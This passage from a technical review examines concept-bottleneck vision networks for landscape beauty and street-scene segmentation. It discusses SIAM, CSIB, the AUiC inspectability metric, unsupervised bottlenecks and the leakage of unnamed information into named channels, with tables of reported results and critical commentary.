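|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | 0.987 | 0.640 | – |
| SIAM, joint training | 1.01 | 0.607 | 0.418 |
| SIAM, attribute layers frozen | 1.24 | 0.496 | 0.331 |

With joint training, the bottleneck increased the RMSE by 2.3%. Ignoring ties, the baseline ranked about 82% of pairs correctly and SIAM about 80%. Replacing the unnamed features with 33 named maps therefore reduced accuracy only slightly. With frozen attribute layers, however, the RMSE was about 25% higher than the baseline's.

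Freezing the concept detectors did much less harm in the street-scene network, probably because the layers after them could be retrained to compensate for their weaknesses. A weighted sum can do little to compensate. The frozen layers had also never been trained on ScenicOrNot photographs.

Seresinhe and colleagues had earlier predicted the ratings with a linear model of the 102 SUN attributes, 205 outdoor place categories such as "castle", and several measures of colour. Its τ was 0.544 on held-out photographs. SIAM did better with only 33 attributes, although the test photographs were different. Most of its advantage seems to come from adjusting f to the ratings. SIAM's templates also use location, which the earlier model did not, but the frozen version has templates too and scored only 0.496. Adjusting f may have made the attribute detectors more accurate on British landscapes, or added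 information about beauty that the attributes' names don't cover (leakage).

Attribute precision also rose during joint training, from 0.331 to 0.418. Marcos and colleagues conclude that the two tasks are related and that learning the ratings did not harm the attributes. The second conclusion is well supported. The first is less certain, because the joint stage also gave f more training on the attribute labels, and they report no control with the same extra training and no ratings. In their 2020 follow-up, precision was 0.610 for a network trained only on attributes and 0.601 for one that also learned the ratings. The follow-up used all 102 attributes, so these figures aren't comparable with SIAM's, but they suggest that the gain in 2019 came mostly from longer training.

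### Ninety photographs labelled by hand

The table gives attribute precision on SUN photographs, but the explanations are for ScenicOrNot photographs. To check the attributes on ScenicOrNot, Marcos and colleagues randomly chose ten photographs from each one-point range of ratings, 90 in all, and four people labelled them with the 33 attributes.

SIAM's attribute precision on these photographs was 0.501 with joint training and 0.449 with the attribute layers frozen. The average agreement between the four people was 0.496. Marcos and colleagues conclude that one can trust the bottleneck when interpreting the scores of ScenicOrNot photographs.

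The result is good evidence that the detectors still work on the second collection. But agreement of 0.496 is low, so the labels are uncertain, and a detector that matches this level of agreement may still differ from any one reader about what is in the picture. Ninety photographs are also few for 33 attributes, since a rare attribute may occur in only a handful of them, and an average over all 33 can hide some poor detectors.

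The check also doesn't cover location, because the four people labelled whole photographs. SIAM was trained on whole-photograph labels too, and Marcos and colleagues acknowledge that its maps often don't match the contents of the image well. They suggest adding training images with outlined regions. The check is therefore some evidence that water is present when SIAM detects it, but much weaker evidence that the map shows the water in the right place.

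On the 90 photographs, SIAM's RMSE was 1.22 and the baseline's 1.23, but SIAM's τ was still lower, at 0.700 against 0.747. Very high and very low ratings are much more common in this sample than in the full collection, and Marcos and colleagues say this raises both measures.

### Misread reflections and missing words

To study errors, Marcos and colleagues looked at the test photographs on which SIAM and the baseline disagreed most. For each photograph, they displayed the eight attribute maps that contributed most to the score, each in a frame whose colour and thickness showed the direction and size of its contribution.

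SIAM sometimes mistook a reflection in water or the top of a phone booth for road, which lowered the score. In another photograph, it mistook a reflection on a lake for ice, which raised the score. A reader can compare such a map with the photograph, see that there is no road, and infer that the true score is probably higher. The linear readout would also show how much the score changes without the false road.

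Other errors occurred even though the maps had no obvious mistakes. SIAM scored a vintage tram and a pleasant boat too low because it could describe them only with attributes such as "metal" and "transport", which lower a landscape's score. It scored a landfill too high because the positive contributions of "rugged" and "mountain" outweighed the dirtiness it detected. The baseline did better on these images because it could use features outside the 33 attributes. "Metal" correctly describes the tram, so improving its score would require a new attribute rather than a corrected map.

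The tram is part of a wider pattern. Seresinhe and colleagues found that most man-made features lowered the ratings, but castles, cottages, towers and viaducts raised them. A network that can only classify these structures as man-made will tend to underrate scenes that contain them.

Researchers have tried several ways to improve the vocabulary. The model in *Interpretable scenicness from Sentinel-2 imagery* (2020) uses land-cover classes as its bottleneck, and it predicted the ratings from satellite images about as well as an unconstrained model. In *Concept Discovery for The Interpretation of Landscape Scenicness*, Arendsen, Marcos and Tuia (2020) searched for missing words automatically. They found directions in a network's features that correspond to 628 labelled visual concepts, and aligned these with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that reflect how words are used in text. This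 gave them estimates for words that had no labelled images.

The new words most strongly linked to high ratings included "outcrop" and "archipelago", which could both be useful attributes. They also included "bass", whose nearest visual concept was "guitar", and "profits" was linked to low ratings through the concept "net". A person therefore has to discard the suggested words that make no sense.

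In *Prompt-guided and multimodal landscape scenicness assessments with vision-language models*, Levering, Marcos and colleagues (2024) used volunteers' own descriptions instead of a fixed list. They asked volunteers to imagine British landscapes, describe them and rate them, and collected 136 descriptions from 27 usable responses. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, then estimated how well each description fitted a photograph. In one version, the photograph's score is Σ_j a_j r_j, where a_j is the share of the match that goes to description j and r_j is the volunteer's rating of it. This is also a linear readout, but the volunteers set the weights directly. Levering and colleagues report that the scores agreed with the ScenicOrNot ratings, even though the volunteers never rated a photograph.

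### Explaining a finished network

SIAM cannot use information outside its vocabulary. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) keeps and measures this information. Its method explains an already trained scene classifier without changing the classifier's predictions.

The last layer of such a classifier gives class k the score w_k · a + b_k, where a is the list of features for the image and w_k is a list of weights. Zhou and colleagues first train a linear detector for each of 660 objects and parts, using images in which people have marked where they are. Each detector gives a direction q_c in the same feature space. They then approximate the class weights by a sum of these directions:

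w_k = s_1 q_1 + … + s_n q_n + r

The method adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the remainder *r*. It allows only positive coefficients *s* because negated concepts are harder to understand. Multiplying both sides of the equation by *a* splits the class score into a contribution from each concept and one from the remainder.

For one living room, the wall contributed 24.8% of the score, the sofa 9.3%, the table 6.25% and the remainder 40.2%. The remainder averaged 65.9% for ResNet-50, so the 660 concepts left most of the network's behaviour unexplained. Zhou and colleagues note that even a huge vocabulary might not eliminate the remainder, since some useful visual features may not correspond to any human concept.

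Marcos and colleagues based SIAM on this decomposition but allowed no remainder, so the explanation accounts for the whole score, though the predictions are slightly less accurate. SIAM retrains its features to fit the attributes and predicts one score instead of choosing among 365 kinds of scene, so the figure of 65.9% doesn't mean that it discards two thirds of the useful information. But a remainder is a useful warning, because a person who sees that "sofa" and "wall" explain a third of a decision knows to be careful. SIAM always appears to explain everything, even if some of its maps contain more information than their names suggest.

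Zhou and colleagues also asked online workers to choose the more reasonable of two explanations of the same prediction, collecting 200 judgements for each comparison. On average, the workers preferred the decomposition to plain heat maps and to explanations built from the labelled channels of *Network Dissection*. In a second test, workers compared explanations from two networks that had made the same prediction, and they tended to find those of ResNet-50 more reasonable than those of three shallower networks. This suggests that the explanations reflect something about a network's quality, but neither test asked people to find wrong predictions.

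### Groups of attributes

In a linear sum, a road lowers the score by the same amount in a mountain valley as in an industrial estate. In *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, Marcos et al. let the meaning of an attribute depend on what else is in the picture. Their network, the Contextual Semantic Interpretable Bottleneck (CSIB), first predicts a probability a_j for each of the 102 SUN attributes. It then combines these into groups:

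z_i = Π_j a_j^(G_ij),  with G_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j G_ij = 1

The weight G_ij determines how much group i depends on attribute j. The formula is a weighted geometric mean, which works like a soft "and" because the group's value is zero if any attribute with a positive weight has a probability of zero. Suppose a group weights snow and climbing equally. If both have a probability of 0.9, the group's value is 0.9. If climbing falls to 0.1, the value falls to √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while an ordinary average would be 0.5.

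The score starts from the average rating and adds the contributions of the K groups that matter most for the photograph:

y = 4.43 + Σ W_i z_i  (over the top K groups)

Training has three stages:

1. The network learns to predict the attributes.
2. With the network frozen, 150 groups form without any ratings. The loss favours groups that are active in some photographs but not all, and that differ from one another. Random groups would rarely be active, so they would hardly learn anything.
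3. The whole network trains on attributes and ratings together, with a weight of 0.1 on the ratings, as in SIAM.

Only nine of the 150 groups can change the score by about half a point or more. Together they use 27 of the 102 attributes. The Marcos et al. supplement lists these groups with their largest possible contributions.

| Attributes in the group | Points |
|---|---|
| climbing, natural, rugged scene | +2.29 |
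| vacationing/touring, climbing, diving, swimming, warm, natural | +1.21 |
| climbing, rock/stone, ice, snow, natural, rugged scene | +0.86 |
| climbing, ice, snow, cold | +0.52 |
| diving, swimming, bathing, waves/surf, ocean | +0.50 |
| constructing/building, wire, metal, rusty, man-made | −0.62 |
| driving, transporting things or people, asphalt, glossy, matte | −0.84 |
| shingles, brick, natural light, man-made | −0.98 |
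| metal, natural light, man-made | −2.14 |

A person can read this whole table in a minute, but could hardly do the same with SIAM's 33 templates of 121 weights each. Some groups are easy to understand, such as the one for the seaside. Others are strange if one takes "and" literally. One group requires both glossy and matte surfaces, and another requires both climbing and diving. "Climbing" presumably means that a place looks suitable for climbing, since otherwise its presence in four of the five positive groups would be odd.

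### Did the groups improve accuracy?

Marcos et al. tested CSIB only on landscape beauty. The table shows the results on held-out ScenicOrNot photographs.

| Network | Kendall's τ | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | 0.645 | 0.940 |
| CSIB, 1 group | 0.580 | 1.111 |
| CSIB, 2 groups | 0.603 | 1.037 |
| CSIB, 5 groups | 0.609 | 1.018 |
| CSIB, 7 groups | 0.609 | 1.019 |

With one group, the score can't go below 2.29 or above 6.72, so the network can't accurately rate the most beautiful and the ugliest places. Accuracy stops improving at five groups, and the supplement shows no clear gain from allowing all 150.

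The paper describes CSIB's drop in performance from the baseline as similar to SIAM's. This is true of τ, which fell by 0.036 for CSIB and 0.033 for SIAM, but RMSE rose by 8.3% for CSIB and only 2.3% for SIAM. The comparison is imperfect because the two papers used different test photographs and numbers of attributes, but the results give no sign that the groups made predictions more accurate. The groups do make explanations shorter. When Marcos et al. removed the smallest contributions from both networks, CSIB needed far fewer attributes than SIAM to reach a similar τ.

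Marcos et al. also claim that CSIB matches the baseline on photographs from outside ScenicOrNot. They ran both networks on 1.7 million outdoor photographs from Flickr, divided Great Britain into a grid, and compared the average prediction in each cell with the average ScenicOrNot rating there. On a 50 × 50 grid, τ was 0.621 for CSIB and 0.624 for the baseline, and the RMSE was 0.679 and 0.749 respectively. Finer grids gave similarly small differences. They suggest that the baseline's advantage on ScenicOrNot may partly come from overfitting to that collection.

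That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Nobody had rated the Flickr photographs, and those in a cell show different views from the rated ones, which adds noise that can hide a real difference between the networks. CSIB's predictions also stay closer to the average, which tends to lower RMSE when the target is noisy. Staying close to the average doesn't help in the ranking, where CSIB was slightly worse on all three grids.

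To check the groups, Marcos et al. mapped where in Great Britain each was most active. The mountain groups matched areas of bare rock on a land-cover map, the man-made groups matched cities, and the swimming groups matched coasts and lakes. In London, the group containing driving and asphalt was most active around airports and Victoria station, and the one containing wire and rust around industrial and construction sites. The maps are persuasive, but they were compared only by eye, and a detector that is accurate for a region can still misjudge many individual photographs.

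CSIB's explanations of individual errors resemble SIAM's. It scored a boat scene rated 7.17 too low because the scene looked man-made and related to transport. It scored a place with graffiti, rated 2.11, too high because the place looked rugged and suitable for climbing. Marcos et al. point out that no attribute stands for graffiti. But adding a graffiti attribute might not have been enough to correct the second score, because the baseline made much the same mistakes without being limited to the attributes. According to the figure's caption, it scored the two photographs 3.66 and 6.65.

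### Linear, grouped and deep readouts

The bottlenecks for landscapes and street scenes differ in how their later layers, or readout, turn concepts into an output.

| Readout | Example | Can one concept change the effect of another? | How to find the effect of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SIAM | No | Multiply the change by a fixed weight |
| Grouped | CSIB | Yes, within a group | Recalculate the affected groups and choose the top K again |
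| Deep | Semantic Bottleneck Networks | Yes, in any combination | Run the downstream layers again |

A linear readout is easier to follow than a deep one, but SIAM's readers still have to add up 33 contributions, many of them small. CSIB gives the shortest explanations, but it is sensitive to single mistakes because it joins attributes with "and". If the network wrongly gave "climbing" a probability of zero, four of the five positive groups would disappear, and the model would lose nearly all its evidence that a snowy mountain is scenic. In SIAM, the same mistake would change only one attribute's contribution.

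It isn't known which readout people understand best. The papers on SIAM and CSIB report no user evaluation. To assess the explanations, they give examples and, for CSIB, the number of attributes involved. Explanations with fewer attributes are quicker to read, but someone who takes "glossy and matte" at face value may misunderstand a short explanation more easily than a long list of separate contributions.

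## Measuring whether channels match their names

In 2019, Losch and colleagues took the channel names as given. They had fixed every channel's concept before training, which they argued ensures that each channel has a clear meaning from the start. When the "skin" channel responded to a roadside beacon, they still treated it as a skin detector and the response as an error. Their evidence was a set of examples and the deletion tests, which can't show whether the car channels also respond to things that are not car parts.

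Losch and colleagues introduced the Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC), a score for how well channels match concepts, in a 2020 conference paper and developed it further in the 2021 article. They argued that the field had no common scale for inspectability and relied mostly on pictures. The underlying idea, as Losch (2024) explains in *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations*, is that a wheel channel should have high values at wheel pixels and low values everywhere else.

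### From a channel to a score

Losch and colleagues calculate AUiC from images in which people have outlined the concepts:

1. Choose a threshold θ. In every image, let M be the region where channel k exceeds θ, and let L be the labelled region of concept c.
2. Calculate one IoU for the two regions and another for the two backgrounds, M′ and L′, which are everything outside M and L. Average them:

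   mIoU(k, c, θ) = ½ × Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L| + ½ × Σ|M′ ∩ L′| / Σ|M′ ∪ L′|

   The sums run over all images.
3. For each concept, keep the threshold that gives the highest result.
4. Keep the concept with the highest result. Call this result the channel's match score, m_k.
5. For every cut-off ξ from 0.5 to 1, find the share of the K channels whose match score is at least ξ. AUiC is twice the area under this curve:

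   AUiC = 2 ∫ (1/K) Σ_k 1[m_k ≥ ξ] dξ, for ξ from 0.5 to 1

The bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A channel therefore counts at every cut-off between 0.5 and its own match score, which adds m_k − 0.5 to the area before averaging. If no match score is below 0.5, the formula simplifies to

AUiC = average of (2m_k − 1) over all channels

The cut-offs start at 0.5 because a useless channel can score almost that much. Suppose a concept fills a share p of all pixels and the channel never exceeds the threshold. The regions don't overlap, so their IoU is 0. The channel's background covers every pixel, so the background IoU is 1 − p and the average is (1 − p)/2. For a concept that fills 0.1% of the pixels, that is 0.4995. Every channel scores at least this much on such a concept, because the method allows a threshold that the channel never reaches.

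A match score m of 0.55 can reflect little overlap between a channel and its concept. The score averages the region IoU and the background IoU. Since the background IoU can't exceed 1, the region IoU is at least 2m − 1, or 0.10 here. For a rare concept, the background IoU is close to 1, so the region IoU is close to 0.10. When the best-matching concepts are all rare, AUiC is therefore roughly the average overlap between the channels and their concepts.

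### Four channels

The 2021 article gives match scores for four channels of the supervised bottleneck placed after PSPNet's pyramid pooling module. The concepts come from Broden, the labelled image dataset used in *Network Dissection*. The table lists the two best matches for each channel, first by ordinary IoU and then by the new measure.

| Channel trained on | Best matches by IoU | Best matches by mean IoU |
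|---|---|---|
| Person's hair | torso 0.07, painted 0.06 | person 0.57, hair 0.55 |
| Lampshade | painted 0.07, brown 0.06 | shade 0.58, lamp 0.53 |
| Person's foot | torso 0.07, black 0.05 | person 0.53, foot 0.53 |
| Wood | brown 0.07, painted 0.07 | wood 0.53, floor 0.52 |

The match scores are 0.57, 0.58, 0.53 and 0.53. A layer with only these four channels would have an AUiC of

(0.14 + 0.16 + 0.06 + 0.06) / 4 = 0.105

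The curve gives the same result. All four channels pass the cut-offs up to 0.53, two pass those from 0.53 to 0.57, and one passes those from 0.57 to 0.58. The area is 0.03 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0525, and doubling it gives 0.105.

### Fixed and fitted thresholds

Network Dissection uses two fixed thresholds. A channel's region is where its values are in the top 0.5%, and a match requires an IoU of 0.04. Losch and colleagues object that a layer could get a perfect score even if every channel only just passed, which would give a false sense of security. With rare concepts, such a layer would have an AUiC of about 0.04. Bau and colleagues defend the fixed IoU threshold, reporting that changing it alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

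The top 0.5% causes more trouble for channels that output only 0 or 1. If such a channel is on at more than 0.5% of locations, the threshold can end up at 1, and no value exceeds 1. In one layer with 25 channels of this kind, Network Dissection's default settings found a concept for 4 channels, while the fitted thresholds found one for 20. (The formula in *Network Dissection* includes values equal to the threshold, so this failure may depend on how one programs it.)

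The third difference is the background term, which is meant to help small concepts. Ordinary IoU penalizes these heavily for small errors. If a label covers two pixels and a channel marks one of them plus one pixel outside the label, the IoU is only 1/3. In Broden, "painted" covers an average of 1,087.5 pixels per image, while "hair" covers 93.8. With ordinary IoU, the hair channel's two best matches were "torso" and "painted".

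However, the table doesn't show how much the background term helped. A mean IoU of 0.55 for hair implies a region IoU of at least about 0.10, so at the same threshold hair would also have scored higher than "torso" (0.07) by ordinary IoU. The two columns must therefore differ in something besides the background term, most likely the thresholds, and the fitted thresholds may account for much of the improvement.

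The concept that best matches a channel by overlap can also be a poor description of it. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) examines one neuron in a network that recognizes places. Concepts with high IoU, such as "nursery" and "attic", looked rather unlike the images that activated the neuron most strongly. "Throne room" and "fur" looked much more like them and scored highest on AUC, which measures how well the neuron's values separate images with a concept from images without it. This is a single example, and IoU and AUC were correlated across concepts.

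AUiC also gives each channel full credit when several match the same concept, whereas Network Dissection counts different concepts. A layer with 20 good road detectors and nothing else would score well on AUiC, but a reader would learn very little from it. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) combines ideas from both methods in two new measures.

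### The hair channel fits people better than hair

At its best threshold, the hair channel matches labelled people slightly better than labelled hair. The foot channel matches both "person" and "foot" at 0.53. Losch and colleagues describe the assignments in this table as consistent with the trained concepts. That is fair in the sense that the channels respond to roughly the right kind of thing, but too generous if it implies that the "hair" channel specifically detects hair.

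AUiC doesn't measure whether channels match their names. Its fourth step keeps whichever concept fits best, whatever the channel was trained to detect, so the hair channel is scored at 0.57 instead of 0.55. If each channel had to match its own name, the four channels would score 0.095 instead of 0.105. The difference is small here, but it would be large for a channel that detected the wrong concept very well. A channel named "wheel" that detected windows perfectly would add as much to AUiC as a perfect wheel detector.

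Losch and colleagues found further mismatches when they tested the supervised layer after stage 5 of MS-OCRNet. They used Cityscapes-Parts, 100 Cityscapes images in which they had outlined 40 kinds of parts and surfaces, such as wheels, road markings and tree trunks. The "eye" and "ear" channels both matched "head", and the "back" channel matched "torso".

These three cases are partly due to the labels. Cityscapes-Parts doesn't label eyes, ears or backs, so "head" and "torso" were the closest available names. Bau and colleagues had warned that a channel can't match a concept nobody has labelled. But the dataset does label arms, and the "arm" channel still appears to have matched "torso". Network Dissection's method matched the arm, eye and back channels to "leg", so the fitted thresholds at least gave more plausible matches.

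An eye channel is unlikely to locate eyes precisely in a street scene. PSPNet's deep layers have one value for each block of 8 × 8 pixels, and the eye of a pedestrian across the road is much smaller than that, so the channel can do little except respond to the head around the eye.

This affects how much evidence the 70 maps provide. If the "eye", "ear", "nose", "mouth" and "hair" channels all mostly respond to heads, high values in all five are one sign of a person, not five separate signs. The same problem may affect the beacon experiment, which used an earlier network with the same design. If that network's "foot" channel also responded to people in general, a high value on a beacon may have meant "something like a person" rather than a mistaken foot. An engineer who added training images of feet would then be working on the wrong problem.

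Such names are safer to read at the group level, because the evidence supports "this channel responds to people, especially around the head" much better than "this channel detects ears".

### Channels without names

Choosing concepts and collecting labels for them takes a lot of work, and the choice may be wrong. Losch and colleagues therefore also built unsupervised bottlenecks, which need no concept labels. They trained the bottleneck layer and the layers after it together on the segmentation task, and forced the bottleneck to activate only one channel at each location. They reasoned that each channel should then specialize in one kind of thing.

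The layer uses a softmax, as the supervised layer's training losses do, but first divides each channel's value a_k by a temperature T:

share of channel k = exp(a_k/T) / Σ_j exp(a_j/T)

Suppose three channels have the values 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1 their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so all three carry information. At T = 0.1 the first channel's share is above 0.999. Training starts at T = 1, where all the channels can learn, and anneals (gradually lowers) the temperature to 0.01. At test time the largest value becomes 1 and the others become 0.

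The temperature falls quickly. At step t of τ it is

T_t = 0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − t/τ)^10

which gives 0.36 after a tenth of the steps and 0.011 after half of them. (The article prints the starting temperature in place of the first 0.01, but then T would end at 1 and never reach the stated 0.01.)

Losch and colleagues also tried keeping T at 1 and adding a loss that penalized spreading the shares over several channels. To compare this with annealing, they replaced the shares with a single 1 at test time, which should hardly change the mIoU if the network had learned to use one channel at a time. With 2 × 50 channels after stage 4, the annealed network fell only from 75.8% to 75.5% mIoU. The network with the added loss fell from 76.0% to 25.8%, so its information was still spread over many channels.

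"2 × 50" means two bottlenecks side by side, each with 50 channels and one active channel per location. Two channels are therefore active at each location, and the later layers can use the combination. The table gives the segmentation accuracy with annealing and the number of channels that were active at least once in the validation images.

| Placement | Channels | PSPNet: channels used | PSPNet: mIoU | MS-OCRNet: channels used | MS-OCRNet: mIoU |
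|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | – | all | 77.6 | all | 79.6 |
| Stage 3 | 2 × 50 | 33 | 71.7 | 17 | 76.0 |
| Stage 3 | 4 × 50 | 60 | 73.3 | 48 | 77.4 |
| Stage 4 | 1 × 50 | 18 | 72.4 | 12 | 75.9 |
| Stage 4 | 2 × 10 | 16 | 75.0 | 11 | 77.5 |
| Stage 4 | 2 × 50 | 14 | 75.5 | 20 | 77.3 |
| Stage 5 | 1 × 50 | – | – | 23 | 77.2 |
| Stage 5 | 2 × 10 | – | – | 17 | 77.4 |
| Stage 5 | 2 × 50 | – | – | 23 | 78.0 |
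| Pyramid | 1 × 50 | 40 | 77.5 | – | – |
| Pyramid | 2 × 10 | 19 | 75.4 | – | – |
| Pyramid | 2 × 50 | 31 | 75.6 | – | – |

The best unsupervised layer after the pyramid came within 0.1 points of PSPNet, even though it passes on only which channel is active at each location. The best layers at earlier placements lost more, up to 4.3 points after PSPNet's stage 3. Supervised layers, by contrast, lost less at stage 3 than at the last placement. Losch and colleagues say that about 20 channels are enough to keep the full accuracy from stage 4 onwards, but most of these networks were still about two points below their hosts with about that many channels in use.

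### AUiC on three sets of labels

Losch and colleagues measured AUiC with three sets of labels: the 19 Cityscapes classes, Cityscapes-Parts, and Broden with 729 concepts. The table gives the scores they report as numbers. The Cityscapes-Parts row comes from their short workshop version, which used only 11 coarsely labelled images.

| Labels | Bottleneck | Ordinary layer | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
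| Broden | Supervised, late layers | under 0.05 | up to 0.2 |
| Cityscapes-Parts (11 images) | Supervised, block 4 and pyramid | under 0.1 | over 0.3 |
| Cityscapes classes | Unsupervised, stage 4 | 0.05 | nearly 0.6 |
| Cityscapes classes | Unsupervised, stage 5 or pyramid | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The 2020 paper claimed up to a four-fold gain over ordinary layers, and the 2021 article raised this to six-fold, which matches an increase from 0.1 to 0.6. These ratios depend heavily on the very low starting values, and the rounded figures for stage 4 would give almost twelve-fold. The absolute scores are more informative. An AUiC of 0.2 corresponds to an average match score of about 0.6, on a scale where a channel that never fires gets almost 0.5. The named channels are clearly better than ordinary ones but still far from the perfect overlap their names suggest.

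The supervised layers beat the ordinary ones on every set of labels in the 2021 article, and on Broden they also beat the unsupervised ones at every placement. They had an advantage there because they were trained on Broden+, which comes from the same collections. The unsupervised layers had a similar advantage on the Cityscapes classes because the network was trained to predict those classes. Cityscapes-Parts is the fairest test of the three because no network was trained on its labels and its photographs show the kind of street scenes the network has to segment.

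After stage 3, only the supervised layers improved AUiC. Losch and colleagues suggest that a network may need to spread its information over many channels this early.

The high scores of the unsupervised layers also came from networks that were not the most accurate. For each placement, Losch and colleagues chose the version with the best balance of accuracy and AUiC. After stage 4 they chose 1 × 50 channels for both hosts, which reached only 72.4% mIoU in PSPNet and 75.9% in MS-OCRNet, or 5.2 and 3.7 points below the hosts. After the pyramid they chose 2 × 10, which reached 75.4%, over the version that reached 77.5%. The best accuracy and the best AUiC therefore can't be attributed to the same network. Choosing networks partly by AUiC also makes their AUiC look somewhat better than a typical network's.

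### How much depends on the threshold

AUiC scores each channel at its best threshold, but someone looking at a map doesn't know that threshold. Losch and colleagues therefore added a stability score. They keep each channel's best concept, average the mean IoU over all thresholds, recalculate AUiC from these averages, and divide the result by the original AUiC. For example, if a channel's mean IoU is 0.58 at its best threshold and 0.508 on average, its stability is (2 × 0.508 − 1) / (2 × 0.58 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.16 = 0.1.

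The next table gives the stability scores, averaged over the sets of labels. The "narrow" layer is a plain bottleneck without concept labels or annealing.

| Layer | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.099 |
| Narrow | 0.004 | 0.069 | 0.082 |
| Supervised | 0.047 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Unsupervised | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.947 |

The unsupervised layers score close to 1 because their channels are either on or off, so every threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same region. This makes the maps easy to read, since there are no intermediate values to interpret, but a high score doesn't mean the regions are sensible.

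The supervised channels are hardly more stable than ordinary ones, and after the pyramid they are exactly as stable. A channel may have its highest values on its own concept and lower values on several others. Someone who views the full range of values in the "hair" map will then see much besides hair. A published label would be more useful with the best threshold and the match score at that threshold.

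### What is lost without names

The unsupervised layers look better than the named ones if AUiC is the only measure. The supervised layers were the most inspectable in the 2020 paper, but the unsupervised layers were in the 2021 article. However, the unsupervised channels match the Cityscapes classes much better than they match parts. In one MS-OCRNet layer, single channels stood for road, buildings, pedestrians, riders, and bicycles and motorbikes together. After stage 4, the networks used between 11 and 20 channels, close to the number of classes.

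The unsupervised layers therefore roughly move the segmentation to an earlier layer, which Losch and colleagues had avoided in 2019 by leaving out whole objects. A map for "car" in the middle of the network shows where the network has already identified a car, which helps in finding the depth at which it does so. It doesn't show whether wheels, windows or a shadow led to that result. A supervised layer with a much lower AUiC can still explain more, because its channels represent parts.

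To compare the layers by eye, Losch and colleagues took the 20 best-matching channels from each layer and coloured every location by its strongest channel. The supervised layer after stage 5 separated car wheels, bicycle wheels, car windows, legs and torsos. The unsupervised layer produced clean regions that resembled the final segmentation. Ordinary layers gave irregular patches, even though the selection favoured their best channels.

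If channels aren't named in advance, someone also has to work out what each one means after training. AUiC can help name a channel, but only with concepts that people have already outlined in images, so interpreting an unsupervised layer still requires labels even though training it does not. Engineers also can't specify which concepts the layer will learn, so it may not have a channel that a safety check requires, such as one for pedestrians' legs.

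The same problem occurs with sparse autoencoders, a newer tool that rewrites a network's internal values as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) assumes no list of true concepts, so it uses indirect measures. One checks whether the most dominant features point in nearly the same direction, which would suggest that they encode the same thing. This test can reveal repetition, which AUiC misses, but it doesn't show what a feature stands for.

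Channels can also be checked against text instead of outlined images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) puts each concept in a phrase such as "an image of" followed by the concept, turns the phrases into lists of numbers, and measures how closely each part of a network aligns with them. In one audit, the researchers compared the parts involved in predicting "ox" with concepts that are valid evidence for an ox and with others that are spurious. The 70 street-scene channels could be tested the same way against "hair", "head" and "person", or against words that no one has ever outlined in an image. The result would depend on how well the model that links text and images represents those words, and a phrase alone can't show whether the channel responds in the right place.

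## Whether the channels carry more than their names say

AUiC compares the region where a channel exceeds a threshold with the region people outlined. But the layers after the bottleneck receive the channel's exact values, which can vary in ways unrelated to its name. Two experiments with the street-scene networks suggest that this variation matters, and later work on bird photographs shows how unnamed information gets into named channels.

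### A wheel score that separates cars from buses

Suppose a bottleneck had one "wheel" channel for all vehicles, with values of about −4 where there is no wheel, 2 on car wheels and 3 on bus wheels. A threshold of 0 separates wheels from everything else perfectly, so AUiC would give the channel the highest possible score. But the next layer can use a threshold of 2.5 to tell buses from cars. A person looking at the map would think the network had found only a wheel, when an earlier layer had already recognized the bus and passed on the result in the wheel channel.

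This is leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) separates leakage about the task, as in this example, from leakage about other concepts, as when the wheel value rises if there is also a windshield. In both cases, the paper compares the channel with the true concept and counts only information beyond real correlations as leakage. Wheels make it more likely that an object is a vehicle, so a network that uses them as evidence for one isn't leaking.

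Leakage also makes editing unreliable. If the network misses a car's wheel and someone raises the wheel channel's value to 3, because high values mean "wheel", the next layer receives the value that indicates a bus.

### Concepts that don't belong in a street

In 2019, Losch and colleagues tested whether it matters which concepts the bottleneck contains. They placed the layer after PSPNet's pyramid and gave it between 6 and 86 concepts. In one series they picked by hand concepts relevant to streets, and in the other they drew irrelevant ones at random from the rest of Broden+. The relevant concepts gave higher pixel accuracy, especially when there were fewer than about 60, but at 86 the difference was negligible. They conjecture that a set of this size is "over complete", which presumably means it has more channels than the task needs.

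This is hard to explain without leakage. If a concept never occurs in the Cityscapes images, its true value is "absent" at every location, so it can't help tell a road from a building. If its channel helps anyway, the channel must carry information about something else.

The extra information probably comes from the host network, PSPNet. Each detector is a weighted sum of 4,096 features that PSPNet had already learned for recognizing the 19 Cityscapes classes. This sum has a value at every location in the image, so a "sofa" channel can have one typical value on roads and another on the sky. The classifier can recover much of what it needs from 86 such sums, whatever their names.

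Some irrelevant concepts may also resemble relevant ones. A detector trained on horses' legs probably responds to people's legs too. This would make the channels less arbitrary, but it would still be leakage, because the name "horse's leg" would mislead a reader. A real correlation is possible only for concepts that occur in the images, such as a dog on a sidewalk. These concepts must cover very few pixels, so they can't account for much of the accuracy on roads and buildings.

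The main weakness of this control is that it measures only pixel accuracy. As the experiment with different numbers of relevant concepts showed, mIoU can fall much further than pixel accuracy, so relevant concepts may still have been better for poles and motorbikes at 86 channels. The control also doesn't show how much the 70 street concepts leak, since a relevant channel may be useful because of its concept. But it does show that high accuracy is poor evidence that the names describe what the channels carry, because a network with 86 irrelevant concepts had nearly the same pixel accuracy.

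### What the softmax removed

The street-scene bottleneck passes on raw scores. In their 2021 article, Losch and colleagues also trained a version that turns the scores into shares with a softmax. With the bottleneck placed after the pyramid, mIoU was 74.7% with raw scores and 43.0% with the softmax. They trained each version only once, but a difference of 31.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

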